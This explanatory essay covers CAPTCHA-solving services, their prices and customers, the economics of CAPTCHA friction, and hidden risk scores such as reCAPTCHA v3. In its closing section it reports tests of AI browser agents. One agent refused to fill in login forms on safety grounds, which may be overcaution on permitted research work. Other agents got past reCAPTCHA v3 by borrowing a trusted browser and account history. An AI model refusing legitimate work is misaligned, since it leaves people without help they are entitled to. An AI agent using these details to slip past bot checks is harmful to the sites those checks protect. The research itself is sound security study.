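Most websites no longer make their own CAPTCHAs. They get them from a provider such as Google or Arkose Labs, whose code loads the puzzle into the page. If the provider accepts the visitor, it issues a token, a short-lived proof that the website then checks with the provider. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process.)

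Solving services now sell tokens. The attacker's program tells the service which page it wants to get past, and the worker's software fetches the puzzle straight from the provider, as if the worker were visiting that page. Once the worker solves it, the token goes back to the attacker's program, which presents it to the website. Earlier researchers had designed moving, gamelike puzzles that would be difficult to relay frame by frame to a distant worker. Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues point out in *C-FRAME* that this defense fails now that the worker gets the puzzle directly.

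The new arrangement also let researchers see which pages attackers were targeting, because the worker's software has to have the target page's address. In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues could only guess the target from the look of the puzzle. Nguyen and colleagues ran four worker accounts at two services on 92 days between March and August 2023 and recorded every address. Their system altered each request so that the provider returned an error and the worker's software moved on to the next one, so they solved none of the puzzles.

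They recorded 425,257 requests for answers, aimed at 1,417 sites. More than half targeted Twitter, though the paper gives two different counts, about 255,480 and 222,679. Most of the Twitter requests came from attempts to create bot accounts.

To work out what the answers were for, three of the researchers spent more than 200 hours examining the addresses, news reports and published bot code. They set aside organizations with fewer than five requests, which left almost 99 percent of the data, and sorted the rest into 34 categories. The following are some of them:

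| What the answers were for | Requests |
|---|---|
| Creating and running social media accounts | 276,809 |
| Creating and leveling up game accounts | 30,153 |
| Downloading pirated files | 24,652 |
| Exploiting free trials and promotional offers | 11,345 |
| Downloading government records | 7,064 |
| Grabbing delivery jobs on Amazon Flex | 6,739 |
| Buying event tickets | 1,632 |
| Booking scarce appointments | 197 |
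| Filing false claims in class-action settlements | 21 |

Bulk accounts, the problem free email services faced in the early 2000s, dominate the list, but some customers wanted a single thing that was briefly scarce. Requests aimed at a Brazilian ticket seller arrived just as Taylor Swift concert tickets went on sale in June 2023. Others targeted websites for Spanish visas, British driving tests and a New Zealand working holiday visa with a two-hour application window. The false settlement claims came in shortly before the deadlines. The CAPTCHA answer costs much the same in each case, although a ticket or visa appointment can be worth far more to the attacker than a spam account.

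Not every customer is a criminal. Nguyen and colleagues classed data collection from public records and shopping sites as gray or benign, and 19 requests involved people trying to remove their personal details from people-search sites. Some tools that depend on solving services are ordinary commercial products. Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* describes a program that promotes sellers' items on Poshmark, a clothing marketplace, and uses a paid service to get past the site's reCAPTCHA.

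The counts measure demand at two services, and almost 90 percent of the requests came from one of them. Other services may attract different customers. Nguyen and colleagues also could not tell how many of the attacks worked, since a website may accept the token and still block the account for another reason.

### Has the price changed?

Nguyen and colleagues found services charging about $1 to $4 per 1,000 answers and concluded that the trade's economics had changed little since 2010. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists prices from $0.10 to $5.00 at seven services. The table shows these prices beside the earlier figures.

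| Source | Services | Type of puzzle | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motoyama and colleagues, 2009–2010 | 8 | Distorted text | $1–$20 |
| Jin and colleagues, 2023 | 5 | Distorted text | $0.40–$1.39 |
| Jin and colleagues, 2023 | 5 | Puzzles and checks from large providers | $0.60–$3.99 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2023 or later | Several | Puzzles and checks from large providers | About $1–$4 |
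| Ousat and colleagues, 2026 | 7 | Mixed | $0.10–$5.00 |

The bottom of the 2026 range comes from a single service, which charged $0.10 to $1.00. It could not handle products from two of the four providers the researchers tested, and it took more than a minute and a half on the picture puzzles it did handle. Without it, the range would start at $0.60, as it did in 2023. Of the four services on both the 2023 and 2026 lists, three raised their highest price and one left it unchanged, though the two lists may not cover the same types of puzzle.

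Attackers still pay a few dollars per 1,000 answers, but the puzzles have changed. Distorted text has become much cheaper to solve. Between 2010 and 2023, the lowest price per 1,000 fell from $1 to $0.40, and the highest from $20 to $1.39. Over the same period, many websites replaced text with puzzles that take people longer, about 20 to 40 seconds at the services Jin and colleagues tested, compared with 14 seconds in 2010. These harder puzzles seem to have roughly offset the savings from cheaper labor and better software. Adjusted for inflation, the price of an answer has fallen further than the table suggests.

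A listed price does not guarantee an answer. Three of the five services in the 2023 study advertised answers to FunCaptcha, Arkose Labs' puzzle, for $2 to $3.99 per 1,000. When the researchers sent them FunCaptcha puzzles from Microsoft's Outlook sign-up page, all three reported every one as unsolvable. The prices also exclude everything else an attacker needs, such as network addresses and the phone numbers that some sites require after the CAPTCHA.

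### From workers to software

In 2010, software cost too much to compete with paid workers, but by 2021 it could compete on at least one widely used puzzle. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) compared a program with five services that relied on people, using 500 puzzles for each service. The program was more accurate than two of the services, slightly less accurate than the other three, and over 3.5 times faster than the fastest service.

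Services soon began to sell the use of such software, charging by the answer. Of the five services that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023, four advertised that people did all their solving, and the fifth advertised that it used no human solvers. The fifth had the lowest listed price for every type of puzzle and succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on most types, with FunCaptcha the main exception. Its answers were also generally the fastest and varied least in speed, which persuaded the researchers that it was in fact automated.

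By 2026, buyers often couldn't tell whether humans or software were solving their CAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues tested each of the seven services 100 times on every type of puzzle it supported and had the CAPTCHA provider verify every token. On Google's reCAPTCHA v2, all seven succeeded every time. Two took 7 to 11 seconds, which points to software, while three others took roughly 50 seconds to a minute, which fits either human workers or a real browser running behind the service. One of the services that had advertised all-human work in 2023 took 11 to 14 seconds, close to the automated services' speed, which suggests that it too had moved at least partly to software.

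The trial of Halligan inside services that hire only people showed that even these services can't be sure people are doing the work.

Human solvers still matter for the harder tests. Only two of the seven services in 2026 offered to solve picture puzzles from hCaptcha, another provider. On hCaptcha's hard setting, one succeeded every time and the other 58 percent of the time, and both typically needed more than 80 seconds.

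Automation doesn't have to lower prices much, because a service whose software costs almost nothing per answer can charge slightly less than services that use human solvers and keep the difference. List prices therefore reliably indicate what an attacker pays for an answer, but not what it costs to produce.

### How big is the business?

In 2010, a million answers a day at $1 to $2 per 1,000 would have brought in $365,000 to $730,000 a year. That is very little for an industry that could get past the CAPTCHAs of most large websites. A few customers probably provided most of that revenue. The service owner whom Motoyama and colleagues interviewed had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75 percent of his traffic.

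The business has grown since. *Towards understanding the security of modern image captchas and underground captcha-solving services* (2019) identified 152 services. Arkose Labs' *Greasy Opal's CAPTCHA solver still serving cybercrime after 16 years* estimates that a single seller of solving software and related tools had revenue of at least $1.7 million in one year. Arkose Labs sells a competing defense, so it benefits commercially when the threat looks serious.

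The only estimate for the whole market is $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year, which Ousat and colleagues cite from *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022). That paper studies programs that register accounts, so the figure may include more than CAPTCHA answers. If it covered only answers, at $2 per 1,000 it would pay for about 6.6 million to 175 million a day.

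## What does a CAPTCHA still achieve once its answers are for sale?

Anyone can buy CAPTCHA answers for a few dollars per 1,000, but an attacker has to pay for every one he uses. Motoyama and colleagues defend CAPTCHAs as friction, a cost that makes an attack less profitable without making it impossible. If the attacker's revenue doesn't cover the price of the answers, the CAPTCHA has succeeded.

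Suppose a spammer wants to post a million advertisements in the comments of little-read blogs, and each one earns him a twentieth of a cent. Without a CAPTCHA, he would make $500. If each comment required a CAPTCHA answer that cost a tenth of a cent, he would spend $1,000 to earn $500, so he wouldn't bother. Motoyama and colleagues think CAPTCHAs alone may be enough to protect sites like these. But if each advertisement earned a full cent, he would take in $10,000, pay $1,000 for answers and post all of them.

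A CAPTCHA therefore deters abuse that is worth less than the price of an answer, and makes more valuable abuse less profitable. For someone seeking a scarce visa appointment, the price is too small to notice.

### The three aims again

In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues judged that CAPTCHAs had succeeded at telling humans from computers, because nobody had found a general way to solve them with software and writing solvers was not profitable. Neither reason holds today, since Halligan solved puzzles of many types without training on them, and solving services sell software-generated answers.

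CAPTCHAs had already failed to prevent automated access by 2010, when a million answers cost as little as $1,000. At the lowest price Ousat and colleagues found in 2026, a million answers would cost $100.

The remaining aim is to limit automated access, and the argument about friction applies here. Motoyama and colleagues reason that a CAPTCHA keeps out attackers whose businesses are too inefficient to stay profitable after paying for answers. They note that a handful of customers generated most of one solving service's traffic. This fits their argument but supports it only weakly, since a few large customers dominate many markets unrelated to CAPTCHAs.

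### How many messages pay for an account?

Email spam allows a rough calculation. If a CAPTCHA answer costs s and each spam message brings in r on average, a new account has paid for its answer after

s / r messages

Motoyama and colleagues take r from a study of pharmaceutical spam by Kanich and colleagues, who estimated revenue at about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per 1,000 answers, s is $0.001, so the spammer breaks even on an account after 100 messages. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest prices from 2026 and shows the spammer's profit on 1,000 accounts if the provider closes each one after 50 or 1,000 messages.

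| Price per 1,000 answers | Messages to break even | Profit if accounts close after 50 messages | Profit if accounts close after 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10 | $0.40 | $9.90 |
| $1.00 | 100 | −$0.50 | $9.00 |
| $5.00 | 500 | −$4.50 | $5.00 |

The revenue figure is only illustrative. It comes from a single 2008 study, and Motoyama and colleagues advise treating it with caution. The study covered spam sent directly from infected computers, which reaches fewer inboxes than spam from webmail accounts. Motoyama and colleagues had heard that delivery through webmail could sell for more than 100 times as much. If a webmail message also earned 100 times as much, the first message would cover the cost of a $0.001 answer.

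A usable answer also costs more than the list price, because some answers are wrong or arrive too late. In an example from Motoyama and colleagues, a service charges $2 per 1,000 answers, and 70 percent of them are correct and on time, so the customer pays $2.86 per 1,000 usable answers. A spammer with a good solver of his own may pay much less than the market price.

### Costlier checks behind the CAPTCHA

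The table shows that profit depends heavily on how soon the provider closes an account. At $1 per 1,000 answers, closing accounts after 50 messages makes spamming unprofitable. At $0.10, the spammer still makes money at that limit, and the provider would have to close accounts within ten messages to prevent it.

Closing accounts, sending a code to the visitor's phone and showing further CAPTCHAs are all secondary defenses behind the first CAPTCHA. Motoyama and colleagues argue that such defenses cost more to run and bother customers more, so a site should hold them back until the attacker is about to break even. Until then, the CAPTCHA alone keeps the attacker at a loss. If answers get cheaper, the attacker breaks even sooner and the site needs the secondary defenses more often.

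Motoyama and colleagues doubted that website owners had worked out such models carefully, but they saw some sites behaving as if they had. Google, for example, asked for phone verification only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and crossed some threshold, such as several sign-ups from one network address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, but by 2010, according to an anecdote in their paper, they were hard to buy at any price.

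That anecdote is better evidence for phone checks than for CAPTCHAs. Gmail's sign-up page already had a CAPTCHA when a spammer could buy 1,000 accounts for $8, so the CAPTCHA had not made accounts scarce. It may still have helped by sparing most honest users the phone check.

Sellers eventually got around the phone check too, and supplied thousands of phone-verified accounts at $85 to $500 per 1,000. At Kanich and colleagues' revenue figure, an account that costs 8.5 cents has to send 8,500 messages to pay for itself, and one that costs 50 cents has to send 50,000. Even after it was bypassed, phone verification therefore seems to have added far more friction than a CAPTCHA, whose answers cost a tenth of a cent each.

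### What fake accounts cost

The best evidence on account prices comes from *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), a study of the market for fake Twitter accounts done with Twitter's permission. The researchers spent more than $5,000 over ten months on more than 121,000 accounts from at least 27 sellers (Krebs on Security, 2013). Prices ranged from $10 to $200 per 1,000 accounts. Chris Grier, one of the researchers, put the typical price at around $40 per 1,000 (*Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam*, MIT Technology Review, 2013).

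Solving the CAPTCHA probably made up a small part of that price. Boing Boing (2013) reports that the sellers used cheap overseas labor to solve Twitter's CAPTCHAs. A few years earlier, the cheaper solving services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 answers. At those rates, the answers would make up 2.5 to 5 percent of a $40 price, or 10 to 20 percent of the price of the cheapest accounts.

The sellers had other expenses. They needed email addresses, which they created automatically at Hotmail and Mail.ru. They also sent their registrations through infected computers so the accounts would not all come from one place. According to an article from the RCMP, Canada's national police force, the cheaper network addresses cost $6 to $10 per 1,000 computers. Many sellers also kept accounts for months before selling them, because Twitter seemed slower to block older ones.

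The price of an answer may understate the CAPTCHA's burden on account sellers, since a failed attempt can also waste an email address and some time. The Daily Dot reports that sellers who register thousands of accounts still find it worthwhile to risk failed attempts, and raise the resale price. The CAPTCHA therefore makes accounts more expensive for the spammers who buy them.

Twitter's CAPTCHA clearly hadn't made selling accounts to spammers unprofitable, and spammers evidently thought the accounts were worth the price. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the 27 sellers earned $127,000 to $459,000, and that during the months they were active, they registered 10 to 20 percent of all accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. At $40 per 1,000 accounts, that revenue implies sales of roughly three to eleven million accounts.

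Account prices can't show how many people a CAPTCHA deterred, because spammers who decided the expense wasn't worthwhile bought neither answers nor accounts and so don't appear in the market. The Twitter study therefore supports only the conclusion that the cost of answers did little to discourage established sellers. It doesn't show how many small operators stayed away.

The same research produced a secondary defense that seems to have been much more selective. The researchers found patterns that identified the software sellers used to register accounts, and built a detector from them. According to the RCMP article, it caught 95 percent of the fake accounts from this market with a precision of 99.9942 percent, or about 58 mistakes per million accounts flagged. The detector needed no extra work from honest users and put very few of them at risk of a wrongful block, although Motoyama and colleagues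 had written that secondary defenses always burden customers more than CAPTCHAs do.

Twitter shut down many spam accounts and kept new ones out for a while. Boing Boing reports that the account sellers quickly changed their methods and began registering accounts again.

### A vendor's evidence

CAPTCHA providers can observe attacks that outside researchers can't, but they also sell the product. hCaptcha (2026) reports on its own website that it "regularly" sees total attack volume fall by 70 to 90 percent after a site installs its Enterprise product. It says this happens even on sites that already had other protection, such as a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests.

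A drop of that size would matter to the site, but 10 to 30 percent of the attacks would remain, which fits the idea that CAPTCHAs limit abuse without preventing it.

But the figure doesn't show that puzzles caused the drop. hCaptcha's Enterprise product combines puzzles with invisible checks, and the company says most users evaluated by its paid products experience no friction. The figure compares each site before and after installation, with no comparison group of similar sites that didn't install the product. A company is most likely to buy protection during a bad attack, and bad attacks often die down on their own. Attackers may also have moved to other sites, which would help the customer without reducing the total amount of abuse. The post gives neither the number of sites nor the underlying data.

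An independent test would compare a sign-up page with no CAPTCHA, the same page with only invisible checks, and the same page with a visible puzzle, keeping all other defenses the same. It would be better to randomly assign these versions to whole websites or blocks of time than to individual visitors, because an attacker could otherwise reload the page until he got the version without a CAPTCHA. The researchers would then follow the new accounts for several weeks, long enough for attackers to start buying answers. People who didn't know which version each account came through would decide which accounts were abusive.

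The test would also have to count the honest users who gave up. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, planned such measurements before trying hCaptcha. Its *Establish baselines for account creation behaviour* covers what share of people start the sign-up form without finishing it, how long the form takes and how many submissions fail the CAPTCHA. The foundation also prepared to measure the effect on people editing pages. Without baselines like these, a site that installs a CAPTCHA may see its spam decline but not know how many real users it lost.

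### What honest users pay

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) timed people solving the kinds of CAPTCHAs that popular websites use. They recruited 1,400 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who solved a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs. In the main part of the study, 500 people knew their task was to solve CAPTCHAs. Another 500 thought they were testing account creation forms and were shown a CAPTCHA each time they submitted a form.

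The table shows the mean times for some of the puzzles. The last column gives the cost of the time spent during account creation, at $7.50 an hour.

| Puzzle | Seconds when solving CAPTCHAs was the task | Seconds during account creation | Value of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox, easy setting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 1.0 cents |
| Simple distorted text | 9.0 | 10.4 | 2.2 cents |
| reCAPTCHA pictures, easy setting | 16.1 | 26.3 | 5.5 cents |
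| GeeTest slider | 28.2 | 30.4 | 6.3 cents |
| hCaptcha pictures, hard setting | 32.1 | 31.8 | 6.6 cents |
| Arkose Labs picture selection | 34.8 | 42.8 | 8.9 cents |

Across all CAPTCHA types, people took 26.7 percent longer on average when creating an account than when simply asked to solve the puzzles. The two groups also differed in pay and workload, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. The result still suggests that studies using direct requests can underestimate how long CAPTCHAs take on a real website.

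Older participants were slower on nearly every type of CAPTCHA. On the hard hCaptcha puzzles, solving time rose by about 0.28 seconds per year of age, so a 60-year-old would take about 11 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Participants overall rated the slider and the Arkose Labs puzzles above distorted text, even though the slider and Arkose Labs puzzles took much longer.

A later study measured shorter solving times among people who had a real reason to finish. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA v2 to the account creation and password recovery pages of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine. Over about 13 months, 3,625 identified users solved most of the 9,141 CAPTCHAs without knowing that researchers were timing them. The average solving time was 3.53 seconds.

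About 80 percent of the sessions ended with the checkbox, which took 1.85 seconds on average. The others went on to a picture puzzle and took 10.3 seconds in total. Google did not tell the researchers which sessions ended with the checkbox, so they assumed it was the fastest 80 percent. The distribution of times dips at about five seconds, which supports that split.

These conditions were favorable for a CAPTCHA because the users were mostly students, the researchers chose Google's "easy" setting, and most people were on or near the campus network. Later, 108 users answered a survey. Of those who had seen a picture puzzle, 40 percent called it annoying or very annoying, while fewer than 10 percent said the same of the checkbox.

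### Where the 819 million hours come from

The field study became known for its estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. The paper's introduction attributes all of these hours to reCAPTCHA v2, but the calculation later in the paper also includes the older version with distorted text:

- For the old version, 100 million puzzles a day at 9.8 seconds each, over five years, come to 497 million hours.
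- For v2, 100 million a day at 3.53 seconds each, over nine years, come to 322 million hours.

Searles and colleagues value the total at $6.1 billion, using a minimum wage of $7.50 an hour (the federal minimum is $7.25). The least certain number is the 100 million puzzles a day, which dates from 2010 and is assumed not to have changed. They regard it as conservative because the web has grown, but the estimate is directly proportional to it. The result is useful as an indication of scale, and the missing traffic data affect its accuracy far more than the second decimal place of the average solving time.

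The estimate per person is more reliable. At $7.50 an hour, the average reCAPTCHA v2 session in the field study took about 0.7 cents' worth of an honest user's time, and a session with a picture puzzle took 2.1 cents' worth. An attacker who pays $1 to $4 per 1,000 answers spends 0.1 to 0.4 cents on each. Anyone who values their time at even the American minimum wage therefore gives up more to get through than the attacker does.

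The CAPTCHA can still be useful despite this, because an honest user signs up once while a spammer signs up thousands of times. But if 1,000 honest people each spend 0.7 cents' worth of time on it, it has to prevent at least $7 worth of harm in the same period to justify that time. If ten of them give up, and each would have been worth $1 to the site, it has to prevent at least $17 worth.

### People who leave

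There is little good evidence on how many people give up when faced with a CAPTCHA. Elson and colleagues, who designed the cat and dog puzzle Asirra, observed that even relatively simple challenges can drive away "a substantial number of potential customers". Motoyama and colleagues quote this observation but call it anecdotal, and they found little research on how difficulty affects people who are trying to get something done.

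Searles and colleagues tried to measure how often people quit, using a separate group of Mechanical Turk workers. Of the 574 people who started, 174 (30 percent) quit before the end. People in the account creation version were 120 percent more likely to quit than those who knew they would be solving CAPTCHAs. Nearly half of those who quit the account creation version did so before solving a single CAPTCHA.

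This result does not show that a single CAPTCHA would cause a website to lose 30 percent of its visitors. The participants faced ten CAPTCHAs, and nobody got an account at the end. No group did the same tasks without CAPTCHAs, so some of the 174 may have quit because the forms bored them. Doubling the pay halved the quitting rate in the account creation version but raised it by half in the other. The field study doesn't show how many visitors would leave either, because the students needed their accounts and had to finish.

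### People who can't see the puzzle

Blind users may be unable to solve a picture puzzle, so many CAPTCHAs offer a spoken version, but it is much harder. In a 2009 study by Bigham and Cavender, cited in Searles and colleagues' comparison of earlier research, people solved 80 percent of visual text CAPTCHAs but only 39 to 43 percent of audio ones. At that rate, a person needs more than two attempts on average. Blind participants took 50.9 seconds per audio puzzle, compared with 9.9 seconds for visual text.

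Those figures are old and may not describe today's audio puzzles. But software has since become good at audio too. In 2017, Bock and colleagues built a program called unCaptcha that solved 85 percent of reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles in an average of 5.4 seconds, according to the field study by Searles and colleagues. If the 2009 results are still roughly right, the audio option stops blind people more often than it stops programs. Removing it would shut blind people out altogether, but while it is there, an attacker can choose it instead of the pictures.

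Motoyama and colleagues mention helping visually impaired people as one possible lawful use of CAPTCHA-solving services. A blind user would then pay for access that the website gives everyone else for free.

### Should websites retire the visible puzzle?

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 has an immense cost and "no security", and that websites should stop using it. They cite the time people lose, the dislike of picture puzzles, and published attacks in which programs solved the checkbox, picture and audio versions. They also argue that its real purpose is to collect tracking data and free image labels for Google.

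The evidence on what CAPTCHAs cost is stronger than the evidence that they provide no security. The field study did not measure abuse. Everyone in it had to log in to the university's network before reaching the CAPTCHA, so it could not show how many spam accounts a public website would get without one. The published attacks prove that reCAPTCHA v2 doesn't prevent automated access, but it may still limit it, because attackers have to pay for answers.

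The claim about Google's motives is weaker still. The paper values the tracking cookies from reCAPTCHA v2 at $888 billion by assuming that each of 329 billion sessions created a new cookie worth $2.70. The same people return repeatedly, so this counts them many times. The total is well above the $491 billion the paper gives for worldwide digital advertising spending in 2021.

Operators accept part of the criticism. GeeTest, which makes the slider puzzle, says that simple text and image challenges no longer work in 2026. It wants customers to judge a provider by how accurately it decides whom to let in, rather than how hard its puzzles are. hCaptcha relies on invisible checks for most visitors, but says "there is no substitute for an active challenge" on sites that suffer heavy abuse.

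hCaptcha's reason is that attackers now route their requests through residential proxies, which are ordinary home internet connections. Millions of addresses may each make only one or a few abusive requests a day. A rule like Google's in 2010, which required a phone check after several sign-ups from one address, would miss nearly all of them. A puzzle still imposes a cost on each request, however many addresses the attacker has. hCaptcha adds that it replaces any puzzle that programs begin to solve too often.

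The reply is reasonable for attacks by software, though it comes from a company that sells puzzles. It is less convincing for attacks that use paid workers, who can learn each new puzzle. Their answers still cost money, but a site that relies on this needs to know that attackers earn less per request than the fraction of a cent an answer costs, or that its secondary defenses can stop them before they earn more.

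The case for a visible puzzle also depends on how many honest people have to solve it. If every visitor faced the ten-second picture puzzle from the field study, 1,000 sign-ups would take visitors almost three hours in total. The Wikimedia Foundation planned to run hCaptcha on several wikis in a "99.9% passive mode". If only one visitor in 1,000 gets the same puzzle, the total falls to about ten seconds. That saving is only worthwhile if the site can pick the right visitor to test.

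## How did the puzzle become a risk score, and does the score hold?

CAPTCHA providers began collecting information about visitors to decide who should get a puzzle and to spare honest people the work. On many websites, this information has since replaced the puzzle.

### From distorted text to no test at all

The first version of reCAPTCHA made every visitor read distorted text. In December 2014 Google began rolling out a box labeled "I'm not a robot" instead. Google's *Are you a robot?* (2014) presents the box as a way to ask people directly whether they are robots.

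A program can tick a box too, so the tick matters less than what reCAPTCHA has recorded by then, such as how the visitor moved the mouse. If that record is inconclusive, the visitor gets the grid of photographs. Liu (2018), a Google product manager, wrote in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* that about half of users passed with a single click. In the university field study, about 80 percent did so on the easy setting.

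Google dropped the puzzle entirely in reCAPTCHA v3, which Liu announced in October 2018. It works in the background and gives the website a risk score for each visit, and the site decides how to respond. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for other sites, followed with Turnstile in 2022. Turnstile may show a checkbox or nothing, but either way it mainly checks whether the visitor's browser looks genuine.

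Cloudflare markets Turnstile as an alternative to CAPTCHAs. By the original definition, neither Turnstile nor Google's risk-scoring product is a CAPTCHA, because neither gives the visitor a test to pass. Google also keeps its scoring method secret, whereas a CAPTCHA must work even when its design is public.

For providers that still use puzzles, a challenge can be useful even when an attacker passes it, because the provider learns from it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that sliders and picture grids get visitors to move and click, which gives the provider more behavior to analyze. Cloudflare uses information from millions of solved challenges to find network addresses that belong to residential proxies.

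### How the score reaches the website

Nguyen and colleagues studied the documentation of six products, including reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, and found that they all follow the same protocol. On a sign-up page, it works like this:

1. The website's owner registers with the provider and receives two keys. One is public and identifies the site, and the other is a secret between the site's server and the provider.
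2. The sign-up page loads the provider's code, which records the visitor's behavior and details of the browser.
3. When the visitor submits the form, the code sends the provider a summary of what it has recorded, along with the answer to the puzzle if there was one.
4. The provider assesses the visit and sends the browser a token that refers to the assessment.
5. The browser sends the token to the website together with the form.
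6. The website's server sends the token and its secret key to the provider, which replies with a verdict or a score.
7. The website decides what to do with the visitor.

The provider sends the score straight to the website because a visitor who could handle it could change it. Google's tokens expire after two minutes, so an attacker can't stockpile them. A site that uses reCAPTCHA v3 also labels each protected action, such as logging in. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* advises the site to check that the label comes back unchanged, because a mismatch indicates an attempt to falsify the action.

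The last step gives the website more freedom than a puzzle did. Liu suggests that a site could let high-scoring visitors through and ask everyone else for a phone check. Liu also suggests combining the score with facts Google can't see, such as a customer's past purchases, or using it to train the site's own fraud detector. In 2010, sites showed the CAPTCHA first and kept the phone check in reserve. A site that checks a hidden score first can keep the puzzle in reserve too.

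### Where to set the threshold

reCAPTCHA v3 gives scores from 0.0 to 1.0, in 11 levels. A high score is good: Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation describes 1.0 as very likely a good interaction and 0.0 as very likely a bot. Google recommends starting with a threshold of 0.5 and adjusting it to the site's traffic and tolerance for risk.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 sign-ups, 9,000 from people and 1,000 from bots, and blocks every sign-up that scores below its threshold. The numbers in this table are invented.

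| Threshold | Bots blocked | Bots admitted | People blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 600 | 400 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 270 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 stops 200 more bots and turns away 180 more people. Raising it again to 0.7 stops only 100 more bots and turns away another 630 people. That last step makes sense only if one admitted bot does the site more than six times as much harm as one lost customer.

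The right threshold also depends on how common bots are. If only 100 of the 10,000 sign-ups came from bots, a threshold of 0.5 with the same error rates would block 80 bots and 297 people, or almost four people for each bot.

Mistakes do less harm if a low score leads to a phone check instead of a block. If nine out of ten people complete the check, a site with a threshold of 0.7 loses 90 people rather than 900, and a spammer has to find phone numbers for 900 bots.

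### What the visitor gives up

A hidden score saves honest visitors most of the time they used to spend on puzzles. United Nations University cites a case study in which 48 percent of visitors completed a sign-up form with a CAPTCHA, and 64 percent completed it after invisible spam detection replaced the CAPTCHA. The gain is large, but it comes from a single form.

Visitors give up personal data instead. According to United Nations University, reCAPTCHA collects their browsing history, mouse movements and clicks, network address, login status, and device details, including installed fonts. Most visitors never find out that it does. A low score may show up only as a refused sign-up, whereas someone who fails a puzzle knows it and can try again.

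### How widely websites use scores

In the best count of these products, Ousat and colleagues fetched the landing pages of 350,174 of the most visited websites and found at least one of four services on 35,786 of them, or about one in ten.

| Service | Websites | Share of detected websites |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 24,073 | 67% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 8,908 | 25% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 1,642 | 5% |
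| hCaptcha | 1,164 | 3% |

The total is a lower bound, because the crawl covered landing pages and many sites put a CAPTCHA only on their sign-up or login page. Ousat and colleagues consider the proportions more reliable than the total, but they may overstate reCAPTCHA v3's share. Google recommends installing v3 on several pages of a site so that it can observe more behavior, while a checkbox usually appears only next to a form, where the crawl would miss it.

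The count also includes any page that loads the code, even if the site never uses the scores to block anyone. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found a similar gap between detection and blocking when they visited the home pages of 10,000 popular sites with four undisguised automated browsers. Of the sites they scanned successfully, 46 percent checked for at least one sign that only an automated browser would show. But only 15.2 percent of the 10,000 sites blocked the most conspicuous browser, which ran without a visible window, and about 7 percent blocked each of the other three.

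Home pages are probably the most lenient part of a website, since owners want search engines to read them. The study also counted only outright refusals, so it would have missed a site that served the bot a poorer page instead. DataDome, which sells bot protection, reports an even wider gap. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3 percent of 21,491 sites let all ten of the company's automated visitors through.

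### Can attackers buy a good score?

Ousat and colleagues set up seven login pages to test the four services. Two pages used hCaptcha (on its easy and hard settings), two used reCAPTCHA v2 (with and without a checkbox), two used Turnstile (visible and invisible), and one used reCAPTCHA v3. The pages had been online for more than eight months before the final tests, so the providers had time to observe ordinary traffic.

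The seven solving services passed almost every puzzle they offered to solve, but they did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, where the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if it scored above 0.5. Three services never succeeded. The other four succeeded in 26, 30, 41 and 63 percent of their attempts, so the average for all seven was 23 percent.

Ousat and colleagues think the services failed because they produced the token on their own computers, which had little of the browsing history that Google's score depends on. A remote worker can solve a puzzle for someone else more easily than they can pass on a browsing history.

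The average makes reCAPTCHA v3 look stronger than it would be against a customer who shops around, since an attacker can simply pick the best service. That one listed prices of up to $3 per 1,000 answers. If it charges for every token, including those with a low score, then 1,000 successes cost

$3 / 0.63 ≈ $4.76

That comes to just under half a cent per success, compared with 0.3 cents for a puzzle at the same price. At a service with a 26 percent success rate and a top price of $2.99, each success would cost about 1.2 cents. The low scores may also attract attention, just as a run of wrong answers does. reCAPTCHA v3 therefore makes solving services harder to use and somewhat more expensive.

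Six of the services offered to get past Turnstile, and all six succeeded in every trial. Removing the puzzle therefore doesn't by itself make it harder to use a service to get past a defense.

### Reusable trust

Ousat and colleagues also tested eight browser agents. They first ran six of them unmodified, giving each 20 attempts at each page. Manus never got through. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, refused to fill in the login forms on safety grounds. Two agents with built-in CAPTCHA solvers passed puzzle-based defenses. Only one agent consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3, and it ran as an extension inside a person's ordinary browser.

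To find out why, the researchers tested four agents they could run themselves, changing only the browser and account each one used. With unfamiliar browsers and new accounts, all four scored 0.1 on reCAPTCHA v3. With a browser and account that had a long history of normal use, they got through in 18 to 20 of 20 attempts and scored 0.7 to 1.0. The few failures occurred because the agent didn't finish the login.

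The agent's intelligence made no difference to the score. In another test, two agents each made 100 login attempts with each of four language models. They completed 710 of the 800 logins, and all 710 scored at least 0.9. The weakest combination of agent and model completed only 55 percent of its logins because it had trouble with the form, but reCAPTCHA v3 accepted every login it submitted.

Turnstile's decisions depended less on the account than on how an agent operated the browser, and it accepted one agent in every setup and another in none. The study's results table shows the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 rejecting two of the four agents even with the trusted account, but a later passage describes it as accepting all four.

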